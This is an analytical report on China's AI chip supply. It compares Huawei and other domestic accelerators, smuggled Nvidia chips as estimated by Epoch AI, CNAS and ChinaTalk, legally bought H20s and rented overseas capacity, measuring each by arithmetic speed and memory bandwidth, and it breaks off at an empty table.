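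Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200 in performance and describes it as 2.8 times as fast as the H20. The H100 comparison seems to use Huawei's 4-bit speed and Nvidia's 8-bit speed. At 8 bits, the 950PR has half the H100's arithmetic speed, and its bandwidth is less than half the H100's.

### The other Chinese makers

Huawei's Chinese rivals have together sold nearly as many chips as Huawei, but their chips are much weaker. The table combines ChinaTalk's totals from April 2026 with IDC's shipment figures for the first half of the year. IDC gives only market shares for the smaller companies, so the numbers for those companies are approximate.

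| Maker | Total chips (ChinaTalk) | H100e (ChinaTalk) | Chips shipped, January–June 2026 (IDC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (910B and 910C) | 1,250,000 | 701,000 | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 140,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 80,000 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 100,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 60,000 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | Not given |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 | Not given |
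| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,750 | Not given |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 | Not given |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 | Not given |

ChinaTalk estimates the total for Chinese makers at 904,000 H100e (90% interval 560,000 to 1.1 million), excluding a few small firms that publish no specifications. Makers other than Huawei account for about 1.2 million chips but only 23% of the total arithmetic speed. Their chips average 0.17 H100e each, compared with 0.56 for Huawei's.

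These totals are already out of date, and those for several of the smaller companies stop in mid-2025. In the first half of 2026, Cambricon shipped more than half as many chips as ChinaTalk had counted for the company's entire history, and nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers IDC tracks increased their shipments. Other Chinese suppliers are also competing with Huawei for CXMT's memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of it to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

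### Half of the market, or nearly all of it

In December 2025, the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese makers would supply about half of China's high-end AI chips in 2026, in a market that would grow by more than 60%. By August 2026, its forecast of their share had risen to nearly 90%, according to its *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* covered a 90% forecast and named Huawei and Cambricon as the likely main winners.

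The Chinese share can rise this much even if Chinese makers sell no more chips. If Chinese and foreign makers were each expected to sell 100 chips, but the foreign makers sold only 11, the Chinese share would be 90% instead of 50%, and the total would be 111 instead of 200. Chinese output did grow in 2026, but few H200s reached the mainland, partly because Beijing was holding back imports to favour domestic chips. In August, TrendForce still considered H200 shipments highly uncertain.

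Other estimates of the Chinese share are lower. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put it above half in July. IDC estimated that Nvidia had 34% of the market in the first half of the year, with 678,000 chips, and that the five largest Chinese makers had 47%. The other 19% went to smaller suppliers, so the Chinese share was between 47% and 66%, depending on how much of that 19% was Chinese.

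IDC counts all AI accelerators for data centres, whereas TrendForce counts only high-end ones. Nvidia's 678,000 chips can't have been mostly H200s, because hardly any of those had shipped by July. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC doesn't name the products or say whether they include the B200 and B300, which Nvidia can't lawfully sell to China. The 678,000 chips may be weaker cards, smuggled chips or a mixture.

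Eric Xu of Huawei said in the autumn that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC's count for January to June had Nvidia about 100,000 chips ahead. Xu could be right about the months since June, or about revenue, but Huawei acknowledged that reliable figures for Nvidia's share are hard to collect.

### Whether large systems make up for weaker chips

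Huawei mainly compensates for Nvidia's better chips by linking more of its own. The CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of Huawei's 910C chips so they can work on one model, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the Huawei system performs about 300 quadrillion operations a second and uses nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable system. The extra power use may be acceptable in China, which McGuire says generates at least as much electricity as the United States.

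Linking helps most with mixture-of-experts models. An operator can spread the experts over hundreds of chips, so each chip holds only a few and has fewer parameters to read. Each expert then handles requests from the whole system, so every chip processes a larger batch. Epoch AI adds that the chips exchange very small messages here, so the slower links matter less than in other work.

*Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online discussion of the system, presents a more ambitious version of the argument. It estimates that Huawei had imported enough parts for about 1.1 million 910Cs, with the same total 16-bit arithmetic speed as roughly 350,000 Nvidia Blackwells. Combined in a single training system, they would have matched Stargate Abilene, a giant American data centre, as planned for summer 2026. The discussion describes sales to many separate buyers as much more likely.

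Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in the last quarter of 2026 and links up to 8,192 chips, though not all of them can communicate at full speed. Huawei's figure of 2 terabytes a second per chip counts traffic in both directions, and Epoch AI explains that it measures how fast a chip can exchange data with the network, not how fast data reaches a distant chip. Messages across the system pass through shared links that may be congested, and Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how much this slows them. The smaller CloudMatrix avoids that problem, but its links have less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's and weaker software support, as Blablová and Rahman noted of the Chinese network they examined.

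A system of 384 linked chips is probably large enough for inference. Ant Group ran DeepSeek-R1 on groups of 16 H20s, and Yuan and Long estimate that fully using a GPU's arithmetic capacity requires a cluster of up to 320 chips. Systems with thousands of linked chips matter more for training.

Linking chips into larger systems doesn't give Huawei more chips. McGuire calculates that even on his aggressive assumptions Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 racks. To gain on Nvidia through linking alone, Huawei would have to get a larger share of peak speed out of each chip than Nvidia's customers do. H20s reached a larger share of their peak than H100s did in prefill, but they run Nvidia's software. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature, though DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for it in April 2026.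 Epoch AI expects Ascends to fall further short of their peak than Nvidia's chips do.

Huawei also plans faster chips. The 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI expects the 960 to double the 950's performance, but SMIC will make it with the same process, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon in each package. Each chip would then use more of a wafer and would still need HBM.

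## Estimates of smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Together, these chips have about three times the arithmetic speed of all the H20s in the country, although they are far fewer in number. The estimate is much less certain than any count of legal sales because analysts have to infer the total from the few cases that investigators and journalists have found.

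Epoch AI estimated the quantity of smuggled chips in two ways. One estimate starts from chips that disappeared from lawful supply chains outside China, and the other starts from sellers who offer banned chips inside China. The two estimates should roughly agree, because nearly every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then be sold.

### Counting from known cases

For the first estimate, Epoch AI listed twelve cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that someone had diverted AI chips to China or that chips had gone missing. It left out attempts known to have failed. The cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of the cases account for almost 90% of the H100e total.

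The larger of these (141,000 H100e) concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors accuse several of its employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips. They allege that most of the servers ended up in China, but the only ones they explicitly say reached the country were worth $510 million and went there in April and May 2025.

The other large case (111,000 H100e) concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch treats the remaining 50,000 as possibly missing.

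Some or all of those 50,000 chips may never have gone to China. According to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it found. Malaysian records also show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 chips in November 2025. If Nvidia's staff did their count before those chips were in place, that delivery would explain about a third of the difference. However, two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. The Department of Justice (2026) said the criminal investigation was still open in mid-November 2026 and announced no charges against the company.

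Epoch's model reduces the alleged total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then scales it up to allow for smuggling that nobody has detected. The main steps, using a middle value for each input, look like this:

- For Supermicro, Epoch assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. Three quarters of them would be 106,000 H100e.
- For Megaspeed, it assumes that between none and all of the 50,000 chips did. Half would be 55,000 H100e.
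- The other ten cases add about 30,000, which brings the total to 191,000.
- Epoch assumes that reports are about 80% accurate overall, which leaves 153,000.
- Dividing by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light, gives the estimate of all smuggling.

Epoch's median for the detection rate is about 25%, so this example gives roughly 610,000 H100e. The full model, which draws every input at random, has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

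| Detection rate | Estimated total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 260,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The top and bottom rows nearly match the ends of Epoch's interval, so the detection rate alone could produce almost all of the uncertainty. Epoch gives the range for this rate as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note. The number of missing Megaspeed chips that went to China matters less. At a 25% detection rate, the total would fall to about 430,000 if none did and rise to 790,000 if all did.

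Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its median estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It reasons that chip smuggling is easier to detect than many other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. This reasoning is plausible, but tax evasion and corporate fraud are only loosely comparable to chip smuggling.

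The calculation also assumes that large and small schemes are equally likely to be detected. A 25% detection rate implies about 460,000 undetected H100e, equivalent to four more schemes the size of the Supermicro one. If large schemes are harder to hide, either most of the undetected chips came through many small dealers or the total is too high.

### Counting from sellers

The estimate based on sellers uses the method from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells.

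The Wall Street Journal found about 70 sellers advertising banned chips online in July 2024 and confirmed 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist found a similar number in their own search. They assumed the true number could be anywhere from half to double that, which gave a range of 38 to 150 sellers. They also assumed that each seller sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

The geometric means of the two ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller per year, which gives about 118,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million.

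Sales per seller are the weakest input. The news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected suggest an average of about 200 chips a year, which is the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 sellers would handle 15,000 chips a year. Their middle value is higher because the same reports describe single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and a few sellers that large would account for most sales. They acknowledge that journalists are more likely to hear about large orders, so the middle value could be too high.

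Their search of Chinese online marketplaces gives a rough check. They found 57 listings for servers, with an average stock of about 1,200 chips where sellers gave a quantity, and 75 listings for single cards, with an average of 400. That comes to nearly 100,000 chips on offer in December 2024. But this total measures stock rather than a year's sales, only some sellers gave quantities, and some listings were probably fake.

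Epoch AI kept these ranges for 2024 and widened its range for the number of sellers to between 20 and 200 for 2025. It also allowed for much larger sales per seller from April to July 2025, when the new H20 restriction pushed buyers towards smuggled chips. The Financial Times had reported that over $1 billion worth of chips entered China illegally in those months, almost $400 million of it through one seller.

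Some Chinese companies probably arrange their own smuggling instead of buying from these sellers. Epoch assumes the sellers handle about 82% of the trade and scales up the total to match, which would turn 118,000 chips into 144,000. For both years combined, the seller method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Combining the two estimates

Epoch's combined median of 660,000 is closer to its estimate based on sellers (700,000) than to its estimate based on cases (530,000), even though Epoch gives the cases more weight. The combined median is this high because Epoch averages random draws from the two estimates instead of averaging their medians. Both estimates have a long tail of high values, so a very high draw raises the average more than a low draw reduces it.

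For example, suppose each of the two methods is equally likely to give 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million. Averaging every possible pair of draws gives nine equally likely results, in thousands: 300, 400, 400, 500, 650, 650, 750, 750 and 1,000. The median of these averages is 650,000, although each method's median is 500,000.

Averaging also narrows the range. In the example, each method has a one in three chance of giving 1 million, but the average has only a one in nine chance. The narrower range is justified if the two methods make unrelated errors that partly cancel out. But the methods aren't fully independent, because both use some of the same news reports, and the chips that the Financial Times found on sale may include some of the Supermicro chips.

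The estimates can also be combined by picking one of the two methods at random for each draw, which allows for the possibility that one of them is simply wrong. With a 60% weight on the case method and smooth curves fitted to Epoch's published ranges, this gives a median of about 590,000 and an interval of about 190,000 to 1.9 million. Averaging the same curves with the same weight, as Epoch does, reproduces its estimate of 660,000. Combining the estimates differently therefore changes the median by only about 10%, but the true uncertainty is probably wider than Epoch's interval. Epoch AI says the total almost certainly exceeds 300,000, which is a little too strong even for its own interval, because that interval implies more than a 5% chance of a lower number.

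### Earlier estimates

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. In October 2023, when there was little evidence of smuggling, their median forecast for 2024 had been only 12,500. ChinaTalk added its own estimate for 2025 to their 2024 estimate and got 452,000 H100e for the two years, with a 90% interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

The table compares these medians with Epoch's, using Epoch's version of the CNAS figures. The single-year medians don't add up exactly to the median for both years combined.

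| Period | Earlier estimate | Chips | H100e | Epoch AI's chips | Epoch AI's H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 | 103,000 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | ChinaTalk | 378,000 | 452,000 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

For 2024 and 2025 combined, Epoch's total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47% higher in H100e, because Epoch assumes that smugglers brought in more powerful chips. It puts Hopper chips at about 83% of the 2024 total, compared with 67% in the CNAS model, which has more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch assumes that about half the chips were Blackwells, each equivalent to around 2.5 H100s, while ChinaTalk assumes a larger share of H100s.

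The evidence suggests that a large share of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The Financial Times described Nvidia's B200 as the most popular and widely available smuggled chip, and Epoch thinks that most of the missing Megaspeed chips are Blackwells. But this conclusion depends heavily on the two largest cases, and the newest chips may make up a larger share of sellers' advertisements than of their sales.

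ChinaTalk also counted each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as a full H100, although the CNAS model includes many A100s, which have about a third of an H100's arithmetic speed. With the CNAS conversion, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000 H100e.

The three studies only weakly confirm one another because they share sources. Epoch took its seller model from CNAS, ChinaTalk took its entire 2024 figure from CNAS, and both Epoch and ChinaTalk used the Supermicro case and the Financial Times report for 2025. A single new case can also change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, after the Supermicro charges became public in March 2026.

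### The gap in Malaysian trade records

Customs records can be used to check estimates of smuggling without counting sellers or guessing a detection rate. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch, September 2026) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could produce such a gap because exporters have to hide banned chips from Malaysian customs, but selling the chips is legal in China.

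At about $31,000 per chip, the average in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100e. If importers declared black-market prices, which can be one and a half to two times as high, it would buy 50,000 to 70,000 chips. Even 100,000 chips is about a fifth of Epoch's total, but Malaysia is only one route. These chips can't be added to the 660,000, which already covers all routes.

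There are also lawful explanations for the gap:

- **Trade through Hong Kong or Singapore.** Customs agencies usually record imports by the country that made the goods, and exports by their known destination. A Malaysian-made server that travels through Hong Kong can therefore appear in China's records as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's as an export to Hong Kong. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) notes that United Nations trade data treat Hong Kong and China as separate.
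- **Malaysian server factories.** TrendForce (2025) reported that a Supermicro plant in Malaysia began shipping in late 2024 and could make up to 5,000 server racks a month. The Taiwanese maker Wiwynn also has a large plant there. Some of their output may have been ordinary servers, or servers with H20s while those were still legal.
- **Different product codes.** The two countries may classify the same machines differently. The codes are also broad, and Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* points out that they can't separate AI servers from cheap laptops.

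Freight and insurance, which usually count towards the value of imports but not exports, could explain only a small part of a sixfold difference. Trade through Hong Kong is the strongest lawful explanation because it doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake or a false declaration. The records could also miss some smuggling. If Chinese customs listed a smuggled server under Taiwan because it was built there, it wouldn't appear in the Malaysian figures.

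Counts of documented shipments are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a Washington organisation that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, less than half of 1% of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and says the real volume is almost certainly higher.

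### What is known about 2026

The published estimates stop at the end of 2025, and court cases will be slow to provide evidence about later sales. The Supermicro arrests in March 2026 concerned sales in 2024 and 2025, according to *AI Chip Smuggling*, an analysis by the British research institute BISI.

Seizures provide more recent evidence but are a poor guide to the total number of smuggled chips. OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs officers stopped 72 servers worth $13 million in June 2026. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) described another seizure, worth $12.2 million, in October. At $31,000 per chip, the two seizures amount to about 800 chips, compared with Epoch's estimate of 280,000 for all of 2025. Officials said only that the servers were bound for another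 Asian country. More seizures could also reflect better enforcement rather than more smuggling.

Enforcement became stricter. Malaysia has required permits for exports of advanced American AI chips since July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). The US government began requiring licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil in November 2026, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, but that was too late to affect most of that year. Epoch AI thinks the break-up of several large smuggling operations may also have reduced the flow of chips.

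Demand for smuggled chips probably stayed high, since few licensed H200s reached the mainland. The steep rise in H200 prices there made smuggling more profitable but also suggests that smugglers weren't meeting demand. At Epoch's 2025 rate, smugglers would have brought in about 140,000 chips in the first half of 2026. That is a fifth of IDC's count of Nvidia chips for those months, though IDC's count may include smuggled chips.

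Malaysia's government plans to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 19 November 2026). The review may eventually provide better data. Until then, any estimate for late 2026 depends on how much smuggling is assumed for that year. The total would be about 660,000 H100e if no chips were smuggled in 2026, and about 1.1 million if smuggling continued at the 2025 rate.

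## Legal, domestic and smuggled stocks compared

At the end of 2025, legally bought foreign chips supplied a little under a quarter of the arithmetic speed of the AI chips in China, but about half of their memory bandwidth. The H20 accounts for almost all of that difference. Chinese-made chips were the largest stock by arithmetic speed. Smuggled chips roughly equalled the legal stock in ChinaTalk's estimate and clearly exceeded it in Epoch AI's.

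### By arithmetic speed

ChinaTalk has totals for all three stocks, and Epoch AI has a second total for smuggled chips. The table gives the shares both ways.

| Stock at the end of 2025 | H100e | 90% interval | Share, using ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate | Share, using Epoch AI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 25.4% | 22.8% |
| Domestic | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 49.7% | 44.5% |
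| Smuggled (ChinaTalk) | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 24.8% | – |
| Smuggled (Epoch AI) | 663,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | – | 32.7% |
| Total | | | 1.82 million | 2.03 million |

ChinaTalk finds it strange that China may have smuggled in as much computing power as it bought legally. It notes that powerful chips were legal only briefly and that demand was low when the A100 came out in 2020. The H20's low computing power per chip probably matters more. It takes 1.5 million H20s to provide 224,000 H100e, while fewer than 400,000 smuggled chips provide twice that.

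Huawei's 910C accounts for 499,000 of the 904,000 H100e in the domestic total. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that Huawei had cut the 910C's specifications to match the older 910B's, possibly because of manufacturing problems. If so, the domestic total would be about 624,000 H100e. But DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, which is hard to reconcile with the 910B's rating of 34% of an H100.

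### An error in the AMD figure

ChinaTalk's figure for AMD's MI308X must be too high. ChinaTalk counts 32,500 chips as 21,523 H100e, or 0.66 each. A chip that fast would have a total processing performance of about 10,500, more than twice the 4,800 at which the main US export limit begins.

The number probably belongs to the MI300X, the full-strength chip from which AMD derived the MI308X. According to AMD's data sheet, the MI300X performs 1,307 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. Dividing that by the H100's 8-bit speed gives 0.66, so someone seems to have used the wrong chip and mixed two number formats.

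A chip just below the main limit would count as at most 0.30 H100e. If the MI308X also stays below the lower threshold of 2,400, as the H20 does, each chip counts as about 0.15 H100e, and all 32,500 total 4,900 H100e. This reduces the legal stock to 446,000 H100e and its share to 24.7% with ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate or 22.2% with Epoch AI's. The calculations below use the corrected figure.

The date of these sales also looks wrong. ChinaTalk puts them in the same period as H20 sales, which ended in April 2025. But AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, which at $12,000 a chip is exactly 32,500 chips. The count therefore seems to cover one quarter of licensed sales and omit any MI308Xs that AMD sold before the licence requirement, which could explain part of the gap between it and IDC's figure of 160,000 AMD cards for the year.

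### By memory bandwidth

No published estimate gives the total bandwidth of all of China's chips. The table below is an original calculation that multiplies the number of chips of each type by that type's peak bandwidth.

| Chip | Number | Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Total (million TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 2.0 | 0.24 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 3.35 | 0.39 |
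| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 4.0 | 5.98 |
| AMD MI308X and MI250X | 35,500 | 5.3 and 3.2 | 0.18 |
| **All legal chips** | **1,966,000** | | **7.2** |
| Huawei 910B | 600,000 | 1.6 | 0.96 |
| Huawei 910C | 650,000 | 3.2 | 2.08 |
| Nine smaller Chinese makers | 1,195,000 | 1.6 (assumed) | 1.91 |
| **All domestic chips** | **2,445,000** | | **4.95** |
| **Smuggled chips (ChinaTalk)** | **378,000** | about 4.8 | **1.8** |
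| **Smuggled chips (Epoch AI)** | **466,000** | about 5.2 | **2.4** |

With Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, legally shipped chips have 49.4% of the combined bandwidth, domestic chips 34.0% and smuggled chips 16.6%. With ChinaTalk's estimate, the shares are 51.5%, 35.5% and 13.0%.

Several of the inputs are assumptions. The MI308X figure is AMD's stated bandwidth for the MI300X, and it assumes that AMD reduced only the chip's arithmetic performance. The smuggled chips are a mix of A100s, Hoppers and Blackwells. Their average bandwidth assumes that the Hoppers were split evenly between H100s and H200s, because nobody knows how many were H200s.

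The table's least certain figures are those for the smaller Chinese makers, because reliable bandwidth data for their chips are scarce. The table uses the 910B's bandwidth for all of them. If their average were 50% lower, the legal share would be 53% to 55%, and if it were 50% higher, 46% to 48%. The number of H20s matters about as much. With Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, the legal share rises from 45% with 1.18 million H20s to 54% with 1.89 million.

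A stock of many weak chips can therefore have plenty of total memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two imaginary countries with 2 million H100e each, one with 1.55 million mostly strong chips and the other with about 7 million mostly weak ones. It argues that the second would be much worse at inference, partly because its chips have less memory bandwidth. Each chip does have less, but the country's total isn't necessarily lower. Two million H100e of Huawei 910Cs would have about 8.3 million terabytes a second of bandwidth, compared with 6.4 million for the same amount of Nvidia B200s.

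The article's other two arguments are stronger. Weak chips have to exchange more data with one another, over links much slower than their memory. Blackwells also run about twice as fast with 4-bit numbers, an option Hoppers lack. For models that run at 4 bits, the smuggled stock would rise from 663,000 H100e to about 1 million, and the legal share of arithmetic would fall to about 19%.

### The workloads in between

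Each measure is exact only at one extreme. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 74 operations per byte read, long before the other main chips do. The next table applies whichever limit is lower to each chip and uses Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. The second column shows how many simultaneous requests to a dense 8-bit model would produce that ratio of operations to bytes read, counting only the model's parameters.

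| Operations per byte | Requests at once | Legal | Domestic | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 60 | Up to 30 | 49% | 34% | 17% |
| 100 | 50 | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| 200 | 100 | 31% | 46% | 23% |
| 600 or more | 300 or more | 22% | 45% | 33% |

The top row applies to a small company with a few dozen users at a time, and to the attention step in Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs 32 operations per byte. The bottom row applies to reading prompts.

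Ant Group's service is close to the top when it writes answers. It ran 768 requests on each copy of DeepSeek-R1, but each token uses only about an eighteenth of the model's parameters, so a chip uses each parameter for about 42 requests every time it reads it. That is about 85 operations per byte. At that ratio, the legal stock would have about 46% of the country's capacity. However, DeepSeek's attention step needs far more arithmetic, and Ant must also process the prompts.

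For a large service that does both stages, the H20's measured speed of about a third of an H100's is a better guide than either measure alone. At that rate, the legal stock comes to about 720,000 H100e, or 32% to 35% of the total, depending on the smuggling estimate. This adjusts only the H20, but Huawei's chips probably also fall short of their rating. Counting the 910C as 0.6 of an H100 would raise the legal share by about two percentage points.

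Inference may depend on legal chips even more than these shares suggest, because companies want the strongest chips for training. ChinaTalk names the H800 and smuggled Blackwells as the chips that Chinese training clusters need. If companies used all H800s and smuggled chips for training, the remaining legal chips would provide 27% of the arithmetic and 58% of the bandwidth left for inference. In practice, some H800s and smuggled chips also serve users between training runs.

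### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates this capacity at 1.03 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 600,000 to 1.8 million. By its estimates, that is more than any of the three stocks inside China. It based the figure on a list of known projects, mainly a cluster that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and then scaled it up to allow for unreported rentals. ChinaTalk calls this the most uncertain of its estimates.

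King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The lower figure is the sum of rentals that journalists have reported. For the upper figure, King starts with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and subtracts chips in China, chips whose owners don't rent them out and chips that American AI labs use. That leaves about 9 million H100e that anyone could rent, so the upper figure is right only if Chinese companies rent all of them. King thinks the true number is probably near 670,000.

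The upper figure also depends on Epoch AI's leftover category for Nvidia chips whose owners it can't identify. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had overstated this category by about 1 million H100e, as much as ChinaTalk's whole estimate of Chinese rentals, because it hadn't subtracted Oracle's chips properly.

The overseas rentals are large and mostly done openly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, says Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, and many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have five- to seven-year contracts, according to Carnegie. US law allowed these arrangements at the time.

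Rented chips count towards capacity but not stock, because a Chinese company can use them without controlling them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* notes that customers share the hardware and depend on the operator's schedule. The US government can also restrict what foreign data centres do with American chips by attaching conditions to export licences, though it rarely did so before the rule of November 2026. It has no comparable way to stop the use of H20s already in China.

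It is unclear how much the rented chips add to inference in China. ChinaTalk says long-distance delays probably rule out large training runs on them, but Carnegie's account of Alibaba and ByteDance suggests otherwise. Distance shouldn't matter much if the whole run is in one data centre. Chinese limits on sending personal data abroad may be a greater obstacle, and they affect services for mainland users more than training on public text. Much of this capacity may therefore go to training and customers outside China.

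The arithmetic measure also overstates the capacity of rented chips relative to H20s. If all 1.03 million H100e were B200s, they would be about 410,000 chips with 3.3 million terabytes a second of bandwidth, less than half the legal stock's total.

### China's share of the world's AI chips

ChinaTalk estimates that China had access to 2.8 million H100e, including rented chips, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI estimates that the leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide, so China's share was about 14%, with a range of 9% to 24%.

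China's share of ownership is smaller. The chips inside the country amount to 1.8 or 2.0 million H100e, depending on the smuggling estimate, which is 9% to 10% of the world total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers, in any country, don't own the chips they use, so comparing companies by ownership would be misleading. Comparing countries by ownership is more useful for judging which chips a government could cut off.

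These percentages are slightly too high, because Epoch AI's world total includes Huawei and Cambricon but leaves out smaller Chinese makers such as T-Head and Kunlunxin. Adding their chips would raise the total by less than 1%. The gap between chips sold and chips in operation is larger. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025, assuming chips take about three months to go into service. Dividing China's 2.8 million by 16 million would overstate its share of operating chips unless all of China's chips were running too.

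China's share was almost certainly falling in 2026. Nvidia's expected output that year, 23 million H100e, is more than the whole industry had sold before. Adding Huawei's expected 880,000 H100e to the 2.0 million China owned would give China under 7% of the combined total. King projects that China will own less than 5% as much computing power as the United States in 2026. That figure fits the chips each country gains that year better than it fits their total stocks.

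### Failed and retired chips

These totals all include chips that have stopped working. No Chinese operator publishes a failure rate, so the following figures are only an illustration. If 5% of the surviving chips failed each year, the legal stock at the end of 2025 would be about 10% smaller measured by arithmetic capacity and 7% smaller measured by bandwidth. Around 90,000 H20s would have failed. Domestic and smuggled chips are newer on average, so a smaller proportion of them would have failed, but the legal share would fall by only about one percentage point.

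Retirement could remove more capacity. If every chip were retired after three years, the short end of Epoch AI's range, all A100s would be gone by the end of 2025 and all A800s and H800s by the end of 2026. The legal stock from before 2026 would then have lost about half its arithmetic speed but only about 14% of its bandwidth, because all the H20s would still be running.

Chinese companies will probably keep old chips for longer than that. An operator usually retires a chip when its space and electricity could support a better one, and in China better chips are scarce. Rising rents for Hopper chips elsewhere also show that customers still find uses for older hardware. Smuggled chips may be harder to keep running, because ChinaTalk says Nvidia wouldn't service large clusters of them, and it isn't clear how well other engineers can repair them.

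### The effect of Huawei's 2026 output

Huawei's expected output for 2026 would nearly double the domestic stock's arithmetic speed. The 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's model have four times the arithmetic speed of China's H20s but only two thirds of their memory bandwidth, because half are 950PRs, which have slow memory.

The next table adds this output to the 2025 figures, along with about 50,000 H200s to account for the licensed chips that had reached the mainland. It uses Epoch AI's smuggling estimate and assumes no smuggling in 2026 and no chip failures.

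| Stock | H100e, end of 2026 | Share by arithmetic, 2025 → 2026 | Bandwidth, end of 2026 (million TB/s) | Share by bandwidth, 2025 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
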